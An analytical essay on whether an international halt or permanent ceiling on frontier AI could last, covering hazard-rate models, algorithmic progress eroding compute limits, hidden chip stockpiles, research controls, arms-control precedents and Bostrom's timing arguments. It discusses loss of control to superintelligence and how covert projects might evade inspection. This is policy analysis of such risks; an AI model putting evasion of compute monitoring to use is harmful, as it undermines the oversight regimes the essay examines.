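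Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and its sum over time is finite, so civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level. In both of these cases, catastrophe is certain in the long run. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a 65% chance that civilisation never destroys itself.

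Thorstad's criticisms concern a 2020 version of the model, in which consumption drives the risk. He objects that the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes mainly from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. He also doubts that real governments would behave like the planner, because safety is a global public good and each country would prefer others to pay for it.

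The 2024 version partly answers the first objection, since the hazard now rises with the level of technology, but the second remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy and that sufficiently bad policy could overturn their results. The second objection is more serious for an international regime, because the regime's main difficulty is getting rival governments to act as one planner.

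### Is a freeze safe or fatal?

In the same model, if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, stopping all progress at a level with some risk makes eventual catastrophe certain. A world that kept returning to 1924 would repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century until one of them went wrong. According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

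The result concerns a slowdown of all technology, so it does not show that a halt to frontier AI would be fatal. An AI agreement would let vaccines, clean energy and better inspection tools develop as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that slowing particular dangerous technologies may be safer than changing the pace of everything, and they say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

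State risk comes from being at a certain level of technology, while transition risk comes from developing something new. If all the risk is transition risk, complete stagnation is the safest path. One such model compares developing new technology to playing Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger more slowly doesn't help if the total number of pulls stays the same.

Building a superintelligence looks like a transition risk, since a superintelligence can do no harm unless someone builds it. But a ban that somebody might break creates a state risk, because the ban has to hold in every year that the chips and methods exist. A monitoring-only regime therefore replaces the danger of building superintelligence with a continuing danger that someone will break the ban. This may be an excellent exchange for a few decades, but over the very long run it is good only if the yearly risk of a violation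 keeps shrinking.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance through a single controlling authority like Katzke's AI leviathan. Under a regime that only inspects, this could happen only if the regime eventually let someone else build such an AI.

### Would inspection make the hazard fall?

Inspection should reduce at least some of the hazard. A government that can check its rival's data centres has less reason to fear a secret project or to start its own. Inspectors would also improve with practice, and if AI chips could one day monitor themselves, checking would become cheaper and less intrusive. A deal could quite plausibly be safer in its tenth year than in its first.

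Some of the most powerful tools, however, might depend on better AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, says that AI would be fairly weak at enforcement when the deal began but would become much stronger. In Plan A's scenario, reliable lie detection also makes cheating harder, because officials need an excuse to refuse the test. A regime that froze AI would lack some of these tools. For this reason, Lifland guesses that a deal would be more likely to decline under Plan S, the alternative in which frontier development shuts down for years. He acknowledges that advancing AI could also destabilise a deal.

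Even very good inspectors would miss some chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The rest would gradually wear out, so this part of the hazard might fall on its own, unless better training methods allowed a covert project to achieve more with fewer chips. If hidden chips and everything else that inspectors miss kept the hazard at 0.5% a year, the regime would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. It could provide very useful extra time, but nothing close to permanent safety.

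Inspectors can do least about a member that complies fully and then decides to leave. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle disputes about relative power, such as who keeps the technological lead and who may inspect facilities with links to the military. The US government might find a deal that let China catch up unacceptable, while the Chinese government would see one that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman is criticizing Plan A, but a halt has the same problem. Inspections can show each government that the other is complying, but they cannot make the deal attractive to a government that has come to think it could do better alone.

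Richer countries might be more willing to keep such a bargain, as the Kuznets curve suggests, because they have less need for the wealth superintelligence would add. But superintelligence also appeals to governments that want military superiority, and getting richer does not remove that motive.

Breaking the deal would probably also become more attractive as alignment research advanced and leaders became less afraid of losing control, so h may rise with q. In that case the states should resume earlier than the table suggests, because the deal would be most fragile just as the research began to produce results.

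## How long can a limit on compute hold capability down?

A limit on training compute can stop working even if nobody breaks it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but training methods and data keep improving, so developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability.

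As chips get cheaper, more people can also afford to exceed a fixed limit on the number of operations. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar can buy grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $36,000 ten years later.

### Closing a gap of 500

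By September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. We can take the capability that this much compute bought in 2025 as a yardstick. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer can reach the yardstick without exceeding the limit after

T = ln(500) / ln(r) years.

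| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.2× | 34 |
| 3× | 5.7 |
| 6× | 3.5 |
| 20× | 2.1 |
| 60× | 1.5 |

Superintelligence might take far more compute than the capability used as the yardstick here, so the limit could hold it off for longer. But the required compute falls exponentially, and each further factor of ten adds only 2.1 years if it falls 3× a year, or about seven months if it falls 60× a year. If superintelligence would have taken 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2025 methods, the limit would hold it off for about ten years at 3× a year, or 59 years at 1.2×. The rate of progress therefore matters much more than the exact height of the limit.

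### Where the rates come from

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The starting point is a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they made the model and the dataset larger, and assume that both effects grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates together determine how fast the compute needed to reach a given L falls.

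The figure of 6× comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other researchers published with Epoch AI in December 2025. They combine many tests into one capability score C and assume that C = k × log(F) + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimate k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, then use it to calculate b for other models. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, gives the rate of progress. The result depends heavily on the estimate of k, and another version of the calculation gives 20× a year.

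Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, measured this more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year, and his weighted average was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, so he puts little trust in either number. His best guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

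Critics replied that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models make up for less training by computing for longer when they answer. These objections are fair, but the limit may still not hold capability down for long. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times the maximum. Scher's best guess is that an equally capable model would need 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a year later. A critic who called his method unreliable forecast about 3 × 10²³. On either figure, a model as capable as one the agreement would have banned in 2025 could be legal in 2026.

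The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, the initial training on a large dataset, while the other two include some gains from post-training. Scher also measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing capability with little compute, and progress at the frontier may be slower. The estimates also depend on the test used. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute, but seem to explain almost all progress when the target is hard. A rate measured on today's benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on the abilities that a regime most needs to prevent.

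Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and offers a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, the 500-fold gap would close in 2.7 years. Across the interval, it would take between 1.6 and 9 years.

Post-training could shorten this time further. Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single post-training improvement typically raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A developer who starts with a powerful model that predates the agreement doesn't have to close the 500-fold gap. The draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, but some improvements may need much less.

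### Would progress be as fast under a halt?

All these rates come from years when companies trained ever larger models. A halt would end that growth, and there are several reasons to think progress would then slow.

Catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Under a halt, developers could still distil the strongest existing models, so the gap of 500 might close at roughly the catch-up rate. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to find further improvements themselves.

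Some measured algorithmic progress may also be a by-product of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. A company that switched to transformers once and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year. With training compute fixed, this kind of progress would stop. However, the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

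Byrnes uses the same research but reaches a much lower rate than the others. He thinks core learning algorithms have improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. At that rate, the 500× gap would take 24 years to close. He attributes most other gains to better data, distillation, and fitting software to particular hardware, which eventually reaches a limit. Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model, and his estimate leaves out improvements in data that could well continue under a halt.

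Researchers also need compute to test ideas. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because nobody would have done the necessary trial and error. Another commenter still expects hardware restrictions to fail in the long run.

Progress might slow even without a shortage of chips. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) covers computer algorithms in general. Researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of existing ones, but both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have been as good as theory allows, and the easy discoveries may have run out.

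If AI follows this pattern, assuming a constant rate is too pessimistic. If progress starts at 3× a year but ln(r) halves every five years, the 500-fold gap takes 11 years to close. If ln(r) halves every three years, all future improvements multiply to a factor of about 116, and the gap never closes. A compute limit could then last indefinitely, but negotiators would have to choose the limit before they knew how quickly progress would slow.

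### Lowering the limit

The simplest remedy is to cut the limit each year by as much as methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year, the ban would start at 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, although the draft originally lets anyone do that much training without asking. After about eight years the ban would start at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. If methods improve 20× a year, the limit would reach 10²⁰ FLOP in three years.

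The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. At 3× a year, sixteen H100s would become about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. A falling limit would also catch more harmless work, so each cut would probably be harder to negotiate than the last. Lower limits might keep the regime effective for a few more years, but they can't do so for decades if progress is rapid.

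### Restricting research

The draft is therefore also meant to slow the progress itself. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and training methods suited to evading the limits. A Research Controls division would decide which of this research could be done under monitoring and which would be banned. Member states would forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research.

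These rules are a response both to steady progress and to the risk of sudden jumps, which Scher and colleagues worry would give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute developers needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a regime had otherwise held progress to 1.2× a year, a single jump of that size would equal nearly 11 years of progress at that rate.

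A regime with a fixed limit would have to hold progress below 86% a year to maintain a 500-fold gap for ten years, about the delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. For 30 years, the ceiling would be 23% a year. That is plausible if Byrnes is roughly right about core algorithms and the restrictions also slow the other improvements, but it seems very ambitious if the present rate is 10× or 20× a year.

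The inspectors' list of approved methods lets them reject anything unfamiliar in a declared training run without judging how dangerous it is. But the list doesn't stop researchers from developing new ideas elsewhere. Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that seem especially risky.

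Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Nuclear policy offers some encouraging precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private company. In 1994, governments set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, to give them less reason to sell their skills. But AI research differs from nuclear research in that much of the relevant knowledge is already public and many experiments need only ordinary equipment.

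The draft leaves the scope of the ban to the Research Controls division, which would define restricted research and revise the definition as circumstances change. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification would be complex and need continual revision. They expect intelligence services to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but a few people working on an unfamiliar kind of AI might escape attention.

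Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the rules must also cover data preparation, which is difficult because the draft lets people keep running existing models that can produce such data. Inspectors could examine the data for a declared run, but they would need a way to tell an ordinary dataset from one that makes a model unusually capable.

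### Reducing the supply of chips

Chips are easier to track than research ideas. The draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production, and it controls chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because a factory can supply a country for many years after that country leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues also consider gaining time by banning new AI chips or destroying existing ones, but decide that monitored chips are too useful to give up.

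The argument that destruction would gain time assumes that AI methods don't improve. If states dismantled the whole chip industry, rebuilding it might take ten years. But if methods became three times more efficient each year, a developer would by then need about 59,000 times less compute to reach the same capability, and might not have to rebuild the industry at all. Dismantling is much more useful if it also slows research by making experiments scarce and expensive.

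One suggestion in the debate over Plan A relies on this effect. It would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, in the hope of gaining 15 to 30 years. For a 500-fold gap to last that long, progress would have to stay between about 23% and 51% a year. Byrnes's estimate of 30% falls within that range, but the other estimates are far above it.

Chips also wear out, typically within a few years. If a hidden stock lost a fifth of its chips each year while methods improved 1.2× a year, its effective computing power would shrink by 4% a year (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). If methods improved 3× a year instead, it would grow 2.4× a year.

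### A route that needs little compute

Byrnes's argument gives little support to compute limits, despite his low estimate for language models, because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never get there and that researchers will eventually discover a far more efficient learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could then train a human-level AI from scratch. Going from an early system that merely looks impressive to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of people or organisations could do the training, so it would help governments only slightly to know what was happening in every large data centre.

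Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The human genome is small, so the brain's learning algorithm can't be enormously complicated, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Researchers have not found such an algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars, but Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes come surprisingly late, as wheels on suitcases did.

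The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but weaker evidence that researchers will find one soon or that it would run on a gaming chip. Byrnes's guess about hardware depends on his views about what the brain computes, which are controversial.

The argument that scale matters suggests that a compute limit could last longer. If most past gains came from a few ideas that help mainly in large training runs, somebody with a small computer would struggle even to recognise the next one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has described many improvements that look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. But this evidence comes from the kind of AI that companies build now, and Byrnes is talking about a different kind. Both views could be right, because a compute limit might hold back language models for decades and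 then fail within months of someone discovering the kind Byrnes describes.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if a method that needs much less compute succeeded. If researchers had, for illustration, a 2% chance of finding such a method each year, they would have about a 45% chance of finding it within 30 years, and no limit on large training runs would lower that chance directly. Restrictions on research might, but Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate experiments with small models that the idea is not worth discussing.

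### What hidden chips could do

A covert project doesn't have to obey the limit, so the time it needs depends on how many chips it has and how quickly its methods improve. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins, a number invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. The table shows how long a covert project would have to wait before it could reach superintelligence with a year of training, assuming as before that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

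| Hidden H100s | Wait at 1.2× a year | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 32 years | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 44 years | 7.3 years | 4.5 years |

Finding nine-tenths of a hidden project's chips delays it by nearly 13 years if methods improve by 1.2× a year, but by only about two years if they improve by 3×. Good inspections are therefore much more valuable when the regime also slows research. If legal research stops, the project also has to make its own discoveries, with fewer chips and people.

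Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that a given number of hidden chips matters more under a shutdown than under Plan A. Under Plan A, legal developers would keep advancing with far more compute, so a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage. He contrasts this with an imagined world that has dismantled its chip industry. By 2040 people there have adapted, but negotiations over how to restart AI development safely are making no progress. The covert project has improved its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence might follow a few years later, when no legal project would be close to building it.

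This is a serious objection to a long shutdown, but it depends on the hidden project being large. With 1,000 chips, the same project might need decades. Plan A has its own weakness, because it would make companies publish research that a covert project could use. Kokotajlo himself thinks dismantling the chip industry might turn out as well as Plan A or better. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's model of covert projects as a best guess about which members had different intuitions.

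The number of hidden chips also affects what other states can do if they discover the project late. Under Plan A, they would have powerful AI of their own to help them respond. After a long shutdown, they would have to stop the project by older means, such as sanctions or an attack on its facilities, and might have only a few years to do it.

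## Could a permanent ceiling count as an end?

As methods improve, developers can build more capable AI within any fixed limit on compute, so a permanent ceiling would need more than a compute limit in a treaty. Its defenders can argue that it might still hold because people may not need superintelligence to get most of what they want from AI, and may eventually stop wanting superintelligence.

### The case for never building it

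The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the first argument at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls Tool AI, can still be very useful, and people are more likely to keep control of them. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions may know a great deal but does little by itself. Aguirre wants governments to encourage Tool AI and "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence through strict liability for anyone who builds a system with all three properties, with a cap on computing power as a backstop.

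The cap on training would start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the maximum in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In *Close the Gates*, the 2023 version of the essay, Aguirre used 10²⁵ FLOP as an example. The suggested figure rose a hundredfold in about sixteen months, which illustrates how hard it is to set a permanent cap.

Much of what people hope for from AI may be possible under such a cap. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. Biologists with good tools would still find cures, though more slowly, and Aguirre accepts that this delay is a real drawback.

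The 2023 version also considers the usual reasons for wanting superintelligence. Cures for disease, an end to ageing and fusion power would be almost wholly good, but people may be able to get them with tools. Nanotechnology, designer organisms and uploaded minds would bring huge risks of their own. Superhuman planning and advice would in practice mean machines telling people what to do. If this is right, a ceiling would mean giving up less than it first appears.

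The argument most relevant to a permanent ceiling is about power. Suppose a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly. Aguirre expects other companies and governments to see this as a threat to their existence and to try to steal or destroy the system. If several of them ended up with one, each would have to hand more and more decisions to its system to keep pace with the rest. On this view, superintelligence would be unsafe to build even if alignment were solved, so solving alignment would not be a reason to end inspections. But this obstacle is political and could change. Aguirre allows that a stable institution shared by all sides could hold such a system. He sees no prospect of one soon, which is a reason to keep the ceiling until one exists but not obviously a reason to make it permanent.

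Aguirre doesn't insist that the ceiling be permanent. The 2023 version says "not now, perhaps not ever", and both versions would let humanity go further after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the 2023 version for the view that some AI should never exist, and infers that an agreement based on this view would have no relaxation condition, meaning no condition that would loosen its limits once met. That is stricter than Aguirre's position. He stresses that waiting leaves people able to build later, whereas they may not be able to undo the result of rushing. This is a good argument for delay, but a permanent ban would remove the option to build later, which the argument relies on.

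The case for a permanent ceiling therefore depends on the second argument, that people might stop wanting to break it. At first, companies would obey because inspectors were watching. Investors would then move their money elsewhere, and students would choose other fields. After a few decades, most of the people who knew how to train frontier models would have retired, and a politician's proposal to build a superintelligence might seem as absurd as a proposal to bring back duelling. As the number of would-be builders shrank, the hazard rate would fall, perhaps fast enough for the regime to have a real chance of never failing.

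A permanent ceiling has some precedent. Aguirre observes that armies probably could breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have chosen not to, even though nobody prevented them. He adds that the record of preventing great powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

A ceiling maintained by inspectors would provide breathing space and perhaps permanence, but not independence. One maintained by a hardened norm could in principle meet all three standards, since the world would stay safe without any inspectors. So it matters a great deal whether such norms have held when someone had a strong reason to break them.

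### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries have it. Finke points out that no international body had ever gained so much control through a voluntary agreement, and attributes this to how strongly leaders believed in the danger. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

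India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and its inspections improved.

North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced its withdrawal and gone through with it. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the US. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the old notice period remained, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. According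 to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its bombs. Monitoring worked, since inspectors found the discrepancy fourteen years before the test, but other governments could not find a way to stop North Korea that they were willing to use.

The NPT has had one withdrawal in 56 years, which suggests about a 1.8% chance each year that some member will leave. At that rate, the chance that nobody leaves in a century is only about one in six. A single event is weak evidence for any rate, but the larger problem is that an AI ceiling could tolerate far fewer failures than the NPT, since the world has lived with a North Korean bomb for twenty years but might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

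The NPT also left the strongest states with their weapons, whereas an AI ceiling would have to bind the US and China. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer match in that respect. It helped cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but most of the treaties are now gone. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 both had unlimited duration, but each lasted about 30 years. The US left the first in 2002 because it wanted missile defences, and the second in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

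New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. A quarrel about something else was enough to cause this, without either side having to doubt the danger of nuclear war. The draft by Scher and colleagues would initially depend on a council of two rival powers in much the same way.

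### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and possession of germ weapons since 1975. It makes no exception for great powers, so it is closer in scope to an AI ceiling than the NPT is. But it has no inspectorate. Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system, which the US rejected in 2001.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and violated it from the beginning. It used a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged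 the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

This is a discouraging precedent for a norm without inspectors. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and dangerous AI research can look much like ordinary computer science. An AI regime would at least have inspectors, and they would have something large to look for as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips. But the Soviet programme was also large, and it stayed mostly hidden for years.

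The norm has done better elsewhere, and hardly any government would now admit to wanting germ weapons. But generals have never valued them much, because the weapons act slowly, are difficult to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. When President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, he still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Governments may find it much harder to give up a technology that could bring both wealth and military superiority.

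### Cloning and gene editing

Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging case. In 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. No international inspectorate enforces the bans or the declaration, yet in nearly 30 years nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Technical difficulty probably doesn't fully explain this restraint, because Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys with a similar method.

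Human cloning suggests that a norm can last for decades without inspectors when almost nobody has a reason to break it. A cloned child would give a country no advantage over its rivals, and most infertile couples have other ways to start a family.

Editing the genes of embryos is more attractive, because it could spare children and their descendants from inherited disease, and the restraint failed sooner. At an international summit in 2015, leading scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad public support. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in China sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist has announced such a birth, so the norm survived the violation. But some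 American start-ups have since raised money to research embryo editing, which suggests that the norm is not steadily strengthening.

He needed only a small team, and the experiment directly affected three children. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence could come from an efficient algorithm running on ordinary hardware, a team of that size could break an AI ceiling too, with far worse results.

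In all these cases, restraint lasted best when people had little to gain by abandoning it. A norm against superintelligence might strengthen in the same way as long as leaders feared losing control of one, but progress in alignment would weaken that fear. A government that wanted a permanent ceiling might therefore have reason to discourage research that would make superintelligence safer.

### Deaths that superintelligence might prevent

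About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, so a decision never to build one would also lead to deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it would cut everybody's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, it would kill everyone at once. Write x for the chance that it goes badly. Building it now then gives people longer lives on average than never building it if

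(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The threshold for acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years and left the quality of life unchanged, the threshold would fall to 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

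When Bostrom's model includes the option to wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. Never building is best only if the risk starts extremely high and research barely reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the present risk is about that high, so they could accept his calculations and still refuse to build with current methods.

The model counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work, and that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Including future generations makes extinction much worse, and in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. But this supports a long ban more than a permanent one. Future generations might lose little from a century's delay, but a permanent ban could deprive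 them of nearly everything superintelligence might have given them.

Not everyone alive today thinks haste is in their interest. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and he finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

Defenders of a ceiling have a better reply in Bostrom's own analysis. He considers a medical breakthrough, achieved without superintelligence, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a lower risk of death than living ten years at present rates. On the model's figures, about 79% of the people alive at the start would survive the wait, compared with 29% without the breakthrough. If Tool AI delivered medicine that good, most of the deaths from waiting would be avoided. But Bostrom finds that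 even if nobody died any more, building superintelligence eventually could still make sense, provided it would make life much better and safety research kept reducing the risk.

### Other catastrophes and endless surveillance

Superintelligence might also protect humanity from dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid wars. Going without that protection matters far more in a permanent halt than in a short one. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 1% over a 30-year halt. If it continued at the same rate for 10,000 years, humanity would have only about a 3% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

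The risk could fall, because people could develop better vaccines and ways of detecting new diseases. Aguirre thinks governments could use AI tools to make society's defences much stronger. A permanent ceiling therefore depends on humanity eventually solving its other existential problems with such tools alone. That may be possible, but nobody has shown that it is.

The ceiling would also need permanent enforcement, unless the norm against building became strong enough to make enforcement unnecessary. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, warn that central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. Bostrom lists a similar danger among the ways a pause could go wrong.

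Aguirre replies that the monitoring could be narrow. A chip could report how much computing it had done and stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, without revealing anyone's data or models. Several governments could each hold a key, and a minimum number of them would have to approve each permission, so that no single government controlled the system. This is much less intrusive than watching what people do on their computers, and it may be a good answer for a regime that lasts a few decades.

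This answer is weaker for a permanent regime, because better methods and cheaper chips could eventually force inspectors to monitor ordinary computers too. Aguirre himself expects a cap to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, as hardware gets faster.

### Would never building it be a catastrophe?

Even leading supporters of a ban mostly want it to end. Barnett and Scher say a halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", and that humanity could lift it once it had good reason to be confident that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity make the transition to superintelligence.

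Some people who share MIRI's fears also think that never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. By Ord's definition, humanity can suffer such a catastrophe without dying out, if it permanently falls far short of its potential. If ending involuntary death or spreading life across the galaxy requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would give up most of what the future could contain.

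Whether a permanent ceiling could count as an end depends on how much people could achieve without superintelligence, given thousands of years and good tools. It also depends on whether they could later lift the ceiling. If each generation freely chose to keep it, humanity's potential would be unused but still intact, because the next generation could choose differently. If nobody could ever lift it, much of that potential might be lost.

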